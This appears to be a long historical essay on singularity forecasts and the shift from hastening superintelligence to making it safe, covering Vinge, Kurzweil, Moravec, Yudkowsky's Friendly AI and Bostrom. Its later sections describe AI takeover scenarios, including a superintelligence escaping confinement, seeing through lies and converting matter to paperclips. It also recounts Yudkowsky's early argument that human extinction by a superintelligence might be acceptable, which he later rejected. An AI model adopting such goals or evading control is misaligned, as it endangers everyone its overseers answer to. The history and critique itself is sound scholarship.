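Growth continues at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. Economists call a result like this a knife-edge and are suspicious of it, because there is usually no reason for a number to have exactly the required value. Quiggin offered a possible reason. In many problems, such as weather forecasting, steady improvement may require exponentially more computing, so cheap computers bring quick gains at first and slow ones later. (He mistakenly called such problems "polynomial", a term for easier ones.) He guessed that the elasticity was slightly above 1.

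Kurzweil's figures lead to a similar conclusion. He often remarked that spending on information technology had grown by about 18 per cent a year for half a century, after inflation, although each dollar bought twice as much every year. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.2. But the elasticity might change, most importantly if computers become able to do people's jobs, as Kurzweil was forecasting. While computers only help people with their work, a company needs a limited number of them. Once they can do the work themselves, every fall in their price gives the company a reason to buy more computers and hire fewer people, and all the money it spends on wages could go to computing instead. Quiggin's method is a good way to describe the consequences of human-level AI, but it can't show whether anybody will build it.

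Quiggin also found little sign of Kurzweil's acceleration outside electronics. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. One reader objected that Quiggin could have downloaded the book if the publisher had sold the rights, and that a country that flies in fresh apples could fly in books. Still, Americans in 2005 spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often moved more slowly. According to Quiggin, believers in the singularity replied that none of this would matter once people could upload themselves into computers and travel at the speed of light, but that reply assumes the singularity will happen, which was the point in dispute.

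Quiggin remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but thought that even a small chance of such growth was worth planning for. He reprinted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012) and saw no need to change much. In the autumn of 2026 he issued it twice more. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), published in October, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) followed on 29 November and applies the old question to the companies building data centres for AI. The price of running AI models is falling fast and use is growing fast, but the investment pays off only if use grows faster than the price falls.

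He writes there that if superintelligent agents arrive, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise it may transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. In that case, investors will lose most of the money they put into the data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the time, but added that nobody could tell for sure.

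## Why proponents thought it nearly certain

Most of the people who made the singularity famous were far surer of it than Quiggin, though they were not all sure of the same thing. A superhuman machine is possible if nothing in nature rules it out, probable if people will more likely than not build one, and inevitable if they will build one whatever anybody decides. Calling it inevitable is therefore a claim about human choice as much as about machines.

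In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) asks first whether people can build a superintelligent machine, and then whether they would. He finds that most researchers are confident it will become feasible eventually, with estimates ranging from a few decades to a couple of centuries.

### How sure they were

The table ranks six authors from most cautious to most certain, based on their own words. Bostrom's words come from the preface to his 2014 book, and Kurzweil's from a 2001 talk that Fisher and Severini quote. The other new entries come from two popular articles: *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and *Rise of the Robots* (1999) by Moravec.

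| Author | Stated confidence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "somewhat likely" this century, "but we don't know for sure" | Probable |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Probable |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised" if it happens before 2005 or after 2030 | Very probable, and inevitable if possible |
| Moravec, 1999 | "I am sure they will outperform us" | Nearly certain |
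| Minsky, 1994 | "Will robots inherit the earth? Yes" | Certain, with no date |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | "destiny" | Inevitable, with a date |

Good ranks above Bostrom mainly because he allowed 35 years for the event, while Bostrom allowed 86, the rest of the century. Good was certain only about the intelligence explosion that would follow, and that step depends on a premise he didn't state.

Vinge mentions the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his own for thirty years. He says he named definite dates so that nobody could accuse him of always meaning thirty years from now. Later he writes that "maybe it won't happen at all".

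Moravec was already fairly sure in 1988, when he wrote in *Mind Children*, "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years". By 1999 he was "convinced". He assumed that brains work entirely by physical law and that computers can simulate physical law. If both are true, a powerful enough computer with the right program can do whatever a brain does. Moravec allowed "room for brilliant people to disagree" about this, and said he would be proved wrong if robots had computers as powerful as a whole brain but still could not match some human or animal skill.

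Moravec also left some margin on the date. He thought a typical personal computer needed to become a million times more powerful, which takes twenty doublings. At the 1990s rate of one doubling a year, that would have taken twenty years, but he allowed thirty or forty.

Minsky had less patience with opponents. He wrote that every philosophical proof that machines cannot think assumes its conclusion by supposing some magical ingredient with no detectable properties. He believed human thought has many ingredients and that existing machines lacked dozens or hundreds of them, but he expected researchers to find the missing ones and put them into computers.

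These are good arguments against the claim that thinking machines are impossible, which well-known critics such as the philosopher John Searle were making at the time. They don't show that anybody will find the missing ingredients, let alone by 2040. Perhaps Moravec and Minsky were so sure partly because their most prominent opponents had chosen the hardest position to defend. Once they had refuted that position, they had few people left to argue with about whether thinking machines were probable.

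Kurzweil made the strongest claims. In one article, he calls the singularity the "most profound and transformative event" people have ever faced and says that it is about to begin. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a magazine profile, reported that his next book would present the quickening pace of technology as "unstoppable". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes him as treating an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is, in the account's own words, "not just likely but inevitable".

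Some confident proponents took the dangers seriously. Vinge was both sure the singularity would come and frightened of it. Minsky calculated that if a machine working at the scale of atoms took a week to copy itself, there would be a billion copies in less than a year, and he urged care with anything that can reproduce. Moravec had considered the worst outcome and was willing to accept it. In *Mind Children*, he describes a future in which cultural change has swept humanity away and its "own artificial progeny" have taken its place, and says that this is "not oblivion". Because he regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, he counted their success as humanity's own.

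### Four routes and one trend

Vinge offered his list of four routes to superhuman intelligence as "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". If AI failed, networks, links between people and computers, or biology might still succeed. He had reasoned similarly ten years earlier. In a 1983 column quoted by Fisher and Severini, he wrote that the process that would bring about the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important".

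If the four routes are independent and each has, say, a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 94 per cent.

But Vinge himself wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and a note in a later reprint of Vinge's essay adds that the biological route depends on it too, "in an indirect way". If hardware stops improving, they may all fail for the same reason. The table keeps each route's chance at 50 per cent and changes only how much the routes have in common:

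| Assumption | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All four are independent | 94% |
| Three need the hardware trend, which has an 80% chance of lasting; biology is independent | 88% |
| All four need the hardware trend, which has an 80% chance of lasting | 78% |
| Hardware alone decides the first three; biology is independent | 75% |
| Hardware alone decides all four | 50% |

In the third row, the trend has an 80 per cent chance of lasting. Each route works 62.5 per cent of the time if it lasts and never if it stops, which comes to 50 per cent overall. Even if the trend lasts, there is about a 2 per cent chance that all four routes fail, so the chance that at least one works is 98 per cent of 80 per cent, or about 78 per cent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the trend, and adding more routes of the same kind could not raise the result above 80 per cent because they would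 all fail if the trend stopped.

Each added route makes the prediction more likely to come true but also vaguer, because the routes lead to different outcomes. If biologists improved people's memories, for example, the result would not be the world Good described, and someone who fears runaway machines would not count it as the same event.

Later events have supported the argument better than the arithmetic. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, distinguished three ways of building intelligent machines. Researchers could imitate nervous systems, write programs that reason, or build robots that see and move and improve them step by step, as evolution did with animals. He expected the robot approach to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Kurzweil put his hopes in brain scanning. The abstract of Good's 1965 paper had suggested that the first ultraintelligent machine would most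 likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and of the three guesses this came closest to the neural networks that have brought AI to its present abilities. Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong about the route, but this mattered little to their larger prediction, just as Vinge had supposed. The neural networks did depend on the condition that all the routes shared, enormously faster computers, and that condition was met.

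### Whether competition defeats every ban

None of this shows that people would choose to go ahead, but Vinge thought they had no real choice: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he expected progress to continue. He thought laws against thinking machines, which science fiction writers had imagined, would fail because automation brought such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous machines.

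This fits badly with Vinge's insistence, in the same essay, that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would gain nothing by building one first. His best answer is that he was writing about "every advance in automation", and most advances come well before the machine that nobody can control. A company can profit from replacing its clerks, then its engineers, then its researchers, and this can lead to that machine without anyone wanting or recognising the last step.

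Societies have held back other technologies. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay in Quillette (2023), Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, complains that people "so greatly restrained" nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and thinks the world would be better if they hadn't. Each case of restraint tests a different part of Vinge's claim:

- **Nuclear power.** Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France next door went on getting most of its electricity from them. A rival's use of a valuable technology did not force Germany to keep it.
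- **Human cloning.** Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody is known to have done it. But a country gains little over its rivals by cloning people.
- **Biological weapons.** The Soviet Union signed the treaty of 1972 that banned them and then secretly built an enormous programme. This is what Vinge would have expected, although the weapons brought no decisive advantage.
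- **Nuclear weapons.** In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Sixty years later there were nine. This restraint came only after the first bomb.

Nuclear weapons are a weaker counterexample to Vinge's claim than they may seem, because a single builder anywhere would be enough to make the claim true. Nuclear power is a stronger counterexample. The history of computing before 1993 could not support the claim, since nobody had tried to stop computers. As Hanson puts it, people "didn't much fear" them.

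Vinge's claim also gives no date. If a treaty held for fifty years and then collapsed, his claim would be right but his forecast for 2030 would be wrong. Competition is a good reason to think a permanent, worldwide ban would be very hard to keep, but a poor reason to think people can't cause long delays.

Moravec was surer than Vinge that the machines would come, but he had more faith in law. He expected that if governments outlawed converting people into robots, some would do it "clandestinely", and that there would be ugly confrontations when others found out. But he thought voters could tax fully automated companies, have laws built into their software, and require the law-abiding companies to suppress the outlaws. Anyone who wanted to become superhuman would have to leave the earth and give up the vote and legal standing as a human being.

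Fisher and Severini propose adding a "competition explosion" to the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion that Chalmers describes. They also argue that belief in inevitability can bring about what it predicts, because people who are sure that somebody will build the machine have a reason to build it first. A simple game shows when this happens. Two companies each decide whether to build or wait, and the numbers show how good each result is for the company choosing:

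| | The other waits | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the other company waits is q, waiting is worth 3q on average and building is worth 1 + q, so waiting is better when q is more than one half. Two companies facing the same machine and the same dangers will therefore both wait if they trust each other and both build if they consider the race inevitable.

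If the value of building alone rises from 2 to 4, building is worth 1 + 3q, which is always more than waiting, and trust no longer helps. Only an outside authority that changed the payoffs could prevent the race. Vinge had this situation in mind. The two games differ in whether a company that builds alone ends up better off than if everyone had waited, and that depends largely on whether it can control what it has built. So Vinge's belief that nobody could control a superhuman machine weakens his argument that nobody could stop one from being built, at least among competitors who share the belief.

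### Evolution as a guarantee

Kurzweil also drew confidence from the history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs. Physics and chemistry came first, followed by biology, brains and technology. In the fifth epoch, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth the universe "wakes up" as intelligence spreads through it. Fisher and Severini quote him describing this history as a process "of creating patterns of increasing order" and "the ultimate story of our world". If the law of accelerating returns has operated since the Big Bang, it would be odd for it to stop in the twenty-first century.

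Kurzweil explained what he meant by order in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), for which the website asked scientists and other thinkers to name a law after themselves. In his sense, order increases whenever the solution to a problem improves, so a theory that explains more with fewer parts has more order despite being less complex. He noted that his law appears to contradict the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that disorder in a closed system cannot decrease. But the earth is not a closed system. It receives energy from the sun, and living things can build up order while adding disorder elsewhere, as a refrigerator cools its contents by warming the kitchen. This shows that physics allows order to grow, but not that order has to grow.

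Solving a problem better need not lead toward intelligence either. Tapeworms lost the gut their ancestors had because they absorb food that their hosts have already digested, and by Kurzweil's definition this loss increased order.

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had offered another explanation of the trend in his 1996 book *Full House*. The first living things were about as simple as life can be, so their descendants had more room to become complex than to become simpler. The most complex species would have become more complex over time even if each change was equally likely to go either way, although most organisms are still bacteria.

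The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts a cosmic trend much like Kurzweil's but does not infer a singularity from it. He measures the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. By this measure, a person's figure is several thousand times the sun's, because the sun gives off little power for its mass. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that Chaisson also expects intelligence beyond the human level but sees no reason to consider that step more important than earlier ones.

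According to Kurzweil's law, a civilisation needs only a few centuries to get from simple machines to spreading intelligence across the universe. Many stars are billions of years older than the sun, so if other civilisations had arisen, some should have done this long ago. Astronomers see no sign of it. Kurzweil concluded that humanity is probably alone and that its task is to fill the universe with intelligence. But this absence of evidence fits equally well with the view that other civilisations do arise and something usually stops them, in which case the law has failed everywhere else.

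The argument from cosmic order is the most sweeping of the three arguments for inevitability and has the least support. Even if there were a law of cosmic order, it would not guarantee that the trend continued on Earth. An asteroid or a war could end it here while it continued somewhere else.

### Whether the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable. They also put two current executives in this group, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has described the coming future as "unstoppable". As Fisher and Severini read him, Suleyman avoids Kurzweil's idea that the universe has a purpose only by treating technology as having a fate of its own. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, consider the change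 likely. In 2009 Bostrom made it conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible.

They divide sceptics in the same way. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also forecast the distant future but use a different curve. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

The paper's main claim is that the camps are divided by three questions rather than by engineering: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how long a stretch of history a forecaster may extrapolate, and whether progress tends to speed up or slow down. Fisher and Severini think that science cannot settle these questions and that the strongest position rests on "a sort of faith in technology".

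They are right that the strong position is hard to justify. Each added requirement makes an outcome less probable, although alternative routes to it make it more probable. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of three independent requirements should be only 73 per cent sure of all three. To be 99 per cent sure of all three, a forecaster would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each. But the paper's requirement of exponential progress is too strict, because a person can expect human-level AI without believing in such progress and just expect it later.

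The claim about history fits the disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis well, since both worked from much the same data. It is less convincing as a general account, and one of the paper's examples counts against it. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent. Use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent. So a forecast based on a view of history can be proved wrong within twenty years. Researchers can also measure whether AI systems surpass the people whose work they learned from, and whether the systems speed up AI research. Many people's first guess probably comes from their view of history, but they can still revise it.

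Fisher and Severini also distrust the evidence behind the cautious camp. Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and estimated dates from surveys of experts. But only 31 per cent of the people invited to the more recent survey answered, and about 68 per cent of those who did came from conferences run by the survey's organisers. Singularity enthusiasts may have been overrepresented at those conferences, so Bostrom's estimates may reflect their opinions.

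### Prophecy and its critics

In 2000 the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked this outlook in his essay "One Half a Manifesto". He called the outlook cybernetic totalism, the belief that people, culture and nature are all fundamentally information processing, and that computers will soon overtake the rest. Lanier objected that Moore's law applied to hardware but not to software, which was becoming larger and more brittle. He also thought people make computers look intelligent by lowering their own standards. His moral objection was that people who treat technology as an independent force stop taking responsibility for what they do with it. This objection applies to Vinge's argument about competition as well as to Kurzweil's about evolution.

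In a 2007 article, "If and Then", the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit of reasoning. A writer begins with a mere possibility, such as "if engineers can one day connect brains to computers", and then makes a demand on the present, such as "then we must decide now who will have access". By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the possibility as something that will happen, without having given any evidence for it. Nordmann added that people have a limited amount of concern, and that those who devote it to incredible futures have less left for the problems they already have.

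Vinge's "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" has this form, but he gave a reason for moving from the "if" to the "will". Nordmann's complaint fits better where the reason is missing, as when Minsky goes from claiming that brains are machines to stating that people will replace them. The complaint also doesn't rule out precautions, since a householder can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down, provided that somebody has made an honest estimate of the risk.

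Other critics think the singularity is a religious idea. Its joke name, "the rapture of the nerds", refers to the belief of some Christians that Christ will suddenly lift the faithful to heaven. Kurzweil has done little to discourage the comparison. Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the authors feel out of place in the world, expect a perfect new one to replace it soon, and believe that people will enter it in purified bodies. In the modern version, the old world is biological, and the purified body is a robot or a computer program. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win money and prestige.

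Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college, lost her faith, and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In her 2021 book *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, she recognises Christian hopes in those of the singularity's proponents. Christian theologians had long asked how a resurrected person could be the same person who died, and Kurzweil faces the same question when he proposes to copy a mind into a computer. He answers that people are patterns, which can survive a change of material. According to Fisher and Severini, she also finds strong similarities, and possibly a direct historical link, with the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed that evolution was drawing all minds together toward God.

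None of this shows that the forecasts are false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun in an extremely dense state. Some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, but the evidence later supported it. People who warned of nuclear war also described an end of the world, and the missiles they feared existed. Eden complains that calling concern about AI cultish or apocalyptic "delegitimises the debate", because it lets critics dismiss the argument without finding a mistake in it.

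The comparison is still useful for deciding how much weight to give the proponents' confidence as evidence. People are more easily convinced of what they hope for, so when someone who longs to live forever says that death will soon be optional, listeners have reason to discount his confidence and look only at his argument. Minsky reported some evidence of such hopes among scientists. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, but his scientist friends told him they could use many centuries. The discount is largest for Kurzweil, who wanted to live to see his prediction come true, and much smaller for Vinge, who expected the singularity even though he thought it might mean extinction or worse.

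## From hastening the singularity to making it safe

The first people to organise around the singularity wanted to bring it about sooner. Most were Extropians. Hanson held his 1998 debate about Vinge on their mailing list. Max More and Tom Bell had started the group's magazine, *Extropy*, in California in 1988, and chose the name as an opposite to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The Extropians hoped to live indefinitely, improve their own minds and settle space. They distrusted governments, and their principles included "dynamic optimism".

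### As fast as possible

In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. This definition required only belief, but Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted people to act. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he told the mailing list about his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in a message titled *Sites*. Yudkowsky (1996) said the essay contained the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

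Two weeks later, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", another member asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure, since intelligence might level off at some universal limit. He answered with the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, at once or in retrospect, what it can invent, and what it can comprehend. The definition includes only abilities and leaves open what such a mind would want.

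In April 1999 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for Singularitarians. In his announcement, *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that the Extropians talked well about the distant future, but members had complained that they seldom discussed what to do now and that nobody there had the resources to do it. He would admit people who could offer time, brains, influence or money, and would relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The rules excluded discussion of ethics, apart from brief mentions, and of whether a future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss these had to go back to the Extropians.

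*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out how the new group would build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, and companies would pay for improvements because the software would make programming cheaper. A non-profit Singularity Institute would raise money and eventually rent supercomputers for the final version. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010 but preferred 2005. He expected some public opposition and thought the project might have to evade regulations or move to Australia or China.

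The deadline was a response to the danger of nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), not AI. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short war across the whole planet, which a superintelligence could prevent if it arrived first. *The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky (2000) published on the first day of that year, argues that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that "at least intelligence can have conscience". He also argued that waiting would mean more deaths, since 150,000 people died every day and he expected a superintelligence to end death.

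The *Principles* also redefined Mark Plus's word "Singularitarian", with his permission, to mean someone who thought that creating a greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and who worked to that end. The singularity had to come about through technology, not magic or destiny, and a Singularitarian had to want it for everybody, which excluded anyone who hoped to become a god and leave the rest of humanity behind.

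In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The institute soon dropped the open-source plan and intended to have a small private team build the seed AI.

### The argument that a superintelligence would be good

Yudkowsky knew that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The *Principles* considers a machine that breaks people up "into spare atoms", and suggests that the machine might be right and that people would agree with it if they were intelligent enough to understand the issues. He thought that even if he knew any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

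He had worked out the argument behind this in 1997. He reconstructed it eleven years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays about his own mistakes:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
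4. Philosophers have failed to find it for 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for people.
5. A superintelligence could find it and would then act on it, so people should build one.

The second step is sound as far as it goes. Let p be the chance that life has a meaning. An action's expected value is p times its value if life has a meaning, plus (1 − p) times zero. The last term is zero for every action, so it can't affect comparisons between actions.

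The argument could also be used to answer anyone who warned that the machine would wipe out humanity. If wiping out humanity was right, nobody should object to it, and if nothing was right or wrong, there were no moral grounds for objecting to building the machine.

But the fifth step combines two claims, since a mind might discover what people mean by "right" without having any motive to do it. A historian can learn exactly what the Aztec priests held sacred without wanting to sacrifice anyone. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explains that he had assumed, without noticing, that "right" refers to an argument that would compel any mind. Without that assumption, human lives could matter a great deal by human standards while the machine is indifferent to those standards, a possibility his dilemma left out.

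### Friendly AI as a contingency plan

Yudkowsky's first long work on the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, came out in June 2001, less than a year after he founded the Institute. Yudkowsky (2001) defines Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them once it can make plans in the real world, however far it later improves itself. This rules out any method that works only while the machine is weak or misinformed. He writes that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," because a sufficiently intelligent machine would escape confinement or see through a lie. Its designers therefore have to give it goals that it will keep when nobody can force it to.

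Yudkowsky thought a machine would not resent its masters or lust for power unless somebody gave it those feelings, which people got from evolution. He thought most people who worried about AI had the wrong danger in mind, because they imagined that a machine would feel as people do. He discussed a machine that is ordered to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, and turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it, killing everybody without malice. He was fairly hopeful about this case, because people recognise at once that the result is unfriendly, and he believed a machine could learn to make the same judgement.

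The book is much more optimistic than his later work. He predicted that a project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. He also opposed slowing down. As computers became more powerful, building an AI would take less and less understanding, while making it friendly would take as much as ever. With enough computing power, any good hacker might be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it friendly. He therefore thought it best to build a Friendly AI soon after AI first became possible, while only the best researchers could build one. This argument overlooks what researchers might learn about friendliness during a delay.

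Yudkowsky also warned that people who fear every catastrophe equally may choose badly. Suppose a policy has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a situation that is 90 per cent likely to be fatal. Its total danger is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. A policy with a fixed 20 per cent danger is far safer, though it sounds worse to someone who wants no danger at all. He regarded attempts to ban AI as policies of the first kind.

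In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another 2008 essay, he describes his state of mind when he wrote the book. He had not yet admitted that his 1997 argument was wrong. He treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless", in which case the machine would need some other goals. The plan allowed him to raise his estimate of the probability that he had been wrong to 10 per cent, then 20, without ever facing one large mistake. He therefore left most of his strategy unchanged, and still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money.

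A document from the time supports Yudkowsky's account of his change of mind, though he admits that he is unsure of the order of events. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles* he wrote, "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He added in brackets that this was "probably true".

### Intelligence as a way of steering

He gave up the old view entirely in about 2002, while writing a science fiction story. The story contained a mindless device that could force a chosen outcome, and he noticed that it had something in common with human intelligence and natural selection. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes all three as optimisation processes, which narrow the future to a small part of what is possible.

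An optimiser of the kind he had in mind has two main parts. A model predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a utility function scores each outcome. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. A car's navigation program works in roughly the same way. It holds a map, and the driver can ask for the fastest route, the shortest or the one without tolls. A better map and a faster search help the program find the kind of route the driver asked for, but they don't change which kind it looks for.

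On this account, intelligence lies in the model and the search, and the utility function can be anything. Philosophers and AI researchers now call this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals vary independently, like two axes at right angles. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1990s design would certainly have wiped out the human race. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run, presumably because a machine that had not yet learned the meaning of life would collect whatever might turn out to be useful.

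The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected to the thesis on the grounds that anyone who accepts a practical version of it can no longer regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. This doesn't follow, because most people already care about others to some extent, and knowledge helps them act on that care. It would not help a mind that started without any. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay, using the name Roko, objected that real minds, including human ones, don't have a fixed utility function separate from everything else. This is a better objection, since it leaves room for machines whose goals change as they learn, but it doesn't restore the hope that the changes would be for the better. The economist Bryan Caplan disputes much of Yudkowsky's case and found his statement of the thesis full of jargon, but in a reply to him, Caplan (2016) accepted its practical point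 that AIs are not "automatically nice".

The thesis is only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, so anyone arguing that superintelligence is dangerous must also give a reason to expect such goals. Yudkowsky gave one in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that designers may choose the wrong goal, or choose the right one and fail to build it. To illustrate the second failure, he retold a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks happened to have been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead.

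He also discussed a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to value human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and gestures. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that such a capable machine could easily tell a happy person from a tiny picture. It surely could, but its behaviour would depend on whether training had made it value the person or only the signs that the trainers had rewarded. Hibbard treated this as a question about the machine's intelligence, much as Yudkowsky had done in 1997.

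The chapter compares an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When each fission led on average to slightly less than one further fission, the reaction died out. At an average of 1.0006, it doubled about every two minutes. Fermi's team had calculated this beforehand and stopped the reaction when they chose, but AI researchers had no such theory. The chapter also says that engineers cannot add friendliness to a finished AI as a module when they need it. This abandons the book's estimate that friendliness would be a small part of the work.

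### Speed against safety

Shane Legg, a machine intelligence researcher, thought this left Yudkowsky with a hopeless plan. They argued about it in September 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In that essay, Yudkowsky (2008) admits that he should have stopped and said he did not know how to build a safe AI. Legg replied that friendliness would take longer to solve than AI itself, so a group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race and have no effect on the future. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a definite design to work on. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there is no point in being the first to build a machine that destroys everything.

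Both were partly right, because careful work is useless unless someone applies it to the machine that matters, and a group gains nothing by working fast if it can't make its own machine safe. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later.

The old argument for haste can be checked with some simple figures. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity if it comes before superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence removes this danger. Waiting exposes people to nanotechnology but gives researchers time to make AI safer. Whether they should wait depends on how dangerous AI is and how much the time helps:

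| Danger from AI if built at once | Danger from AI after a delay | Survival if built at once | Survival with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| 30% | 10% | 70% | 72% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% | 56% |

Haste is better in the first row, even though the delay would halve the danger from AI, but much worse in the last row. Yudkowsky could therefore fear nanotechnology as much as before and still reverse his advice once he decided that an AI built in a hurry would probably be fatal.

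### Joy, Bostrom and Omohundro

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired in April 2000, before the Singularity Institute existed. He dated his alarm about future technology to a chance meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil's forecasts convinced him that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, but he did not share Kurzweil's pleasure at the prospect.

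Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and spread without further help, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building nuclear weapons also takes rare materials and large factories, but a small group might one day misuse these new technologies with knowledge alone. He therefore called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. He took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as his models, and wanted inspections and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take.

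Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in *Creating Friendly AI*. He pointed out that Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, as if humanity could decide things together. If it could, Yudkowsky wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. As computers got cheaper, AI would come within reach of uncooperative countries, then small factions, then a single hacker. He suggested that Joy's supporters first try to abolish nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses, as a test. Yudkowsky's argument, like Vinge's about competition, is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay.

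In a 1998 paper, "How Long Before Superintelligence?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom used estimates of the brain's computing power, much as Moravec had, to argue that superintelligence might well arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Danger became his main concern in "Existential Risks", which he published in 2002, though Yudkowsky had already cited it in 2001. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve. Bostrom ranked eleven possible sudden disasters by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

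The following year, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom gave what became the famous example of an indifferent machine, a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the earth and then more and more of space into factories for them. Yet the paper also makes the Singularitarians' argument for haste. It recommends building superintelligence "as soon as possible", with great care, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology.

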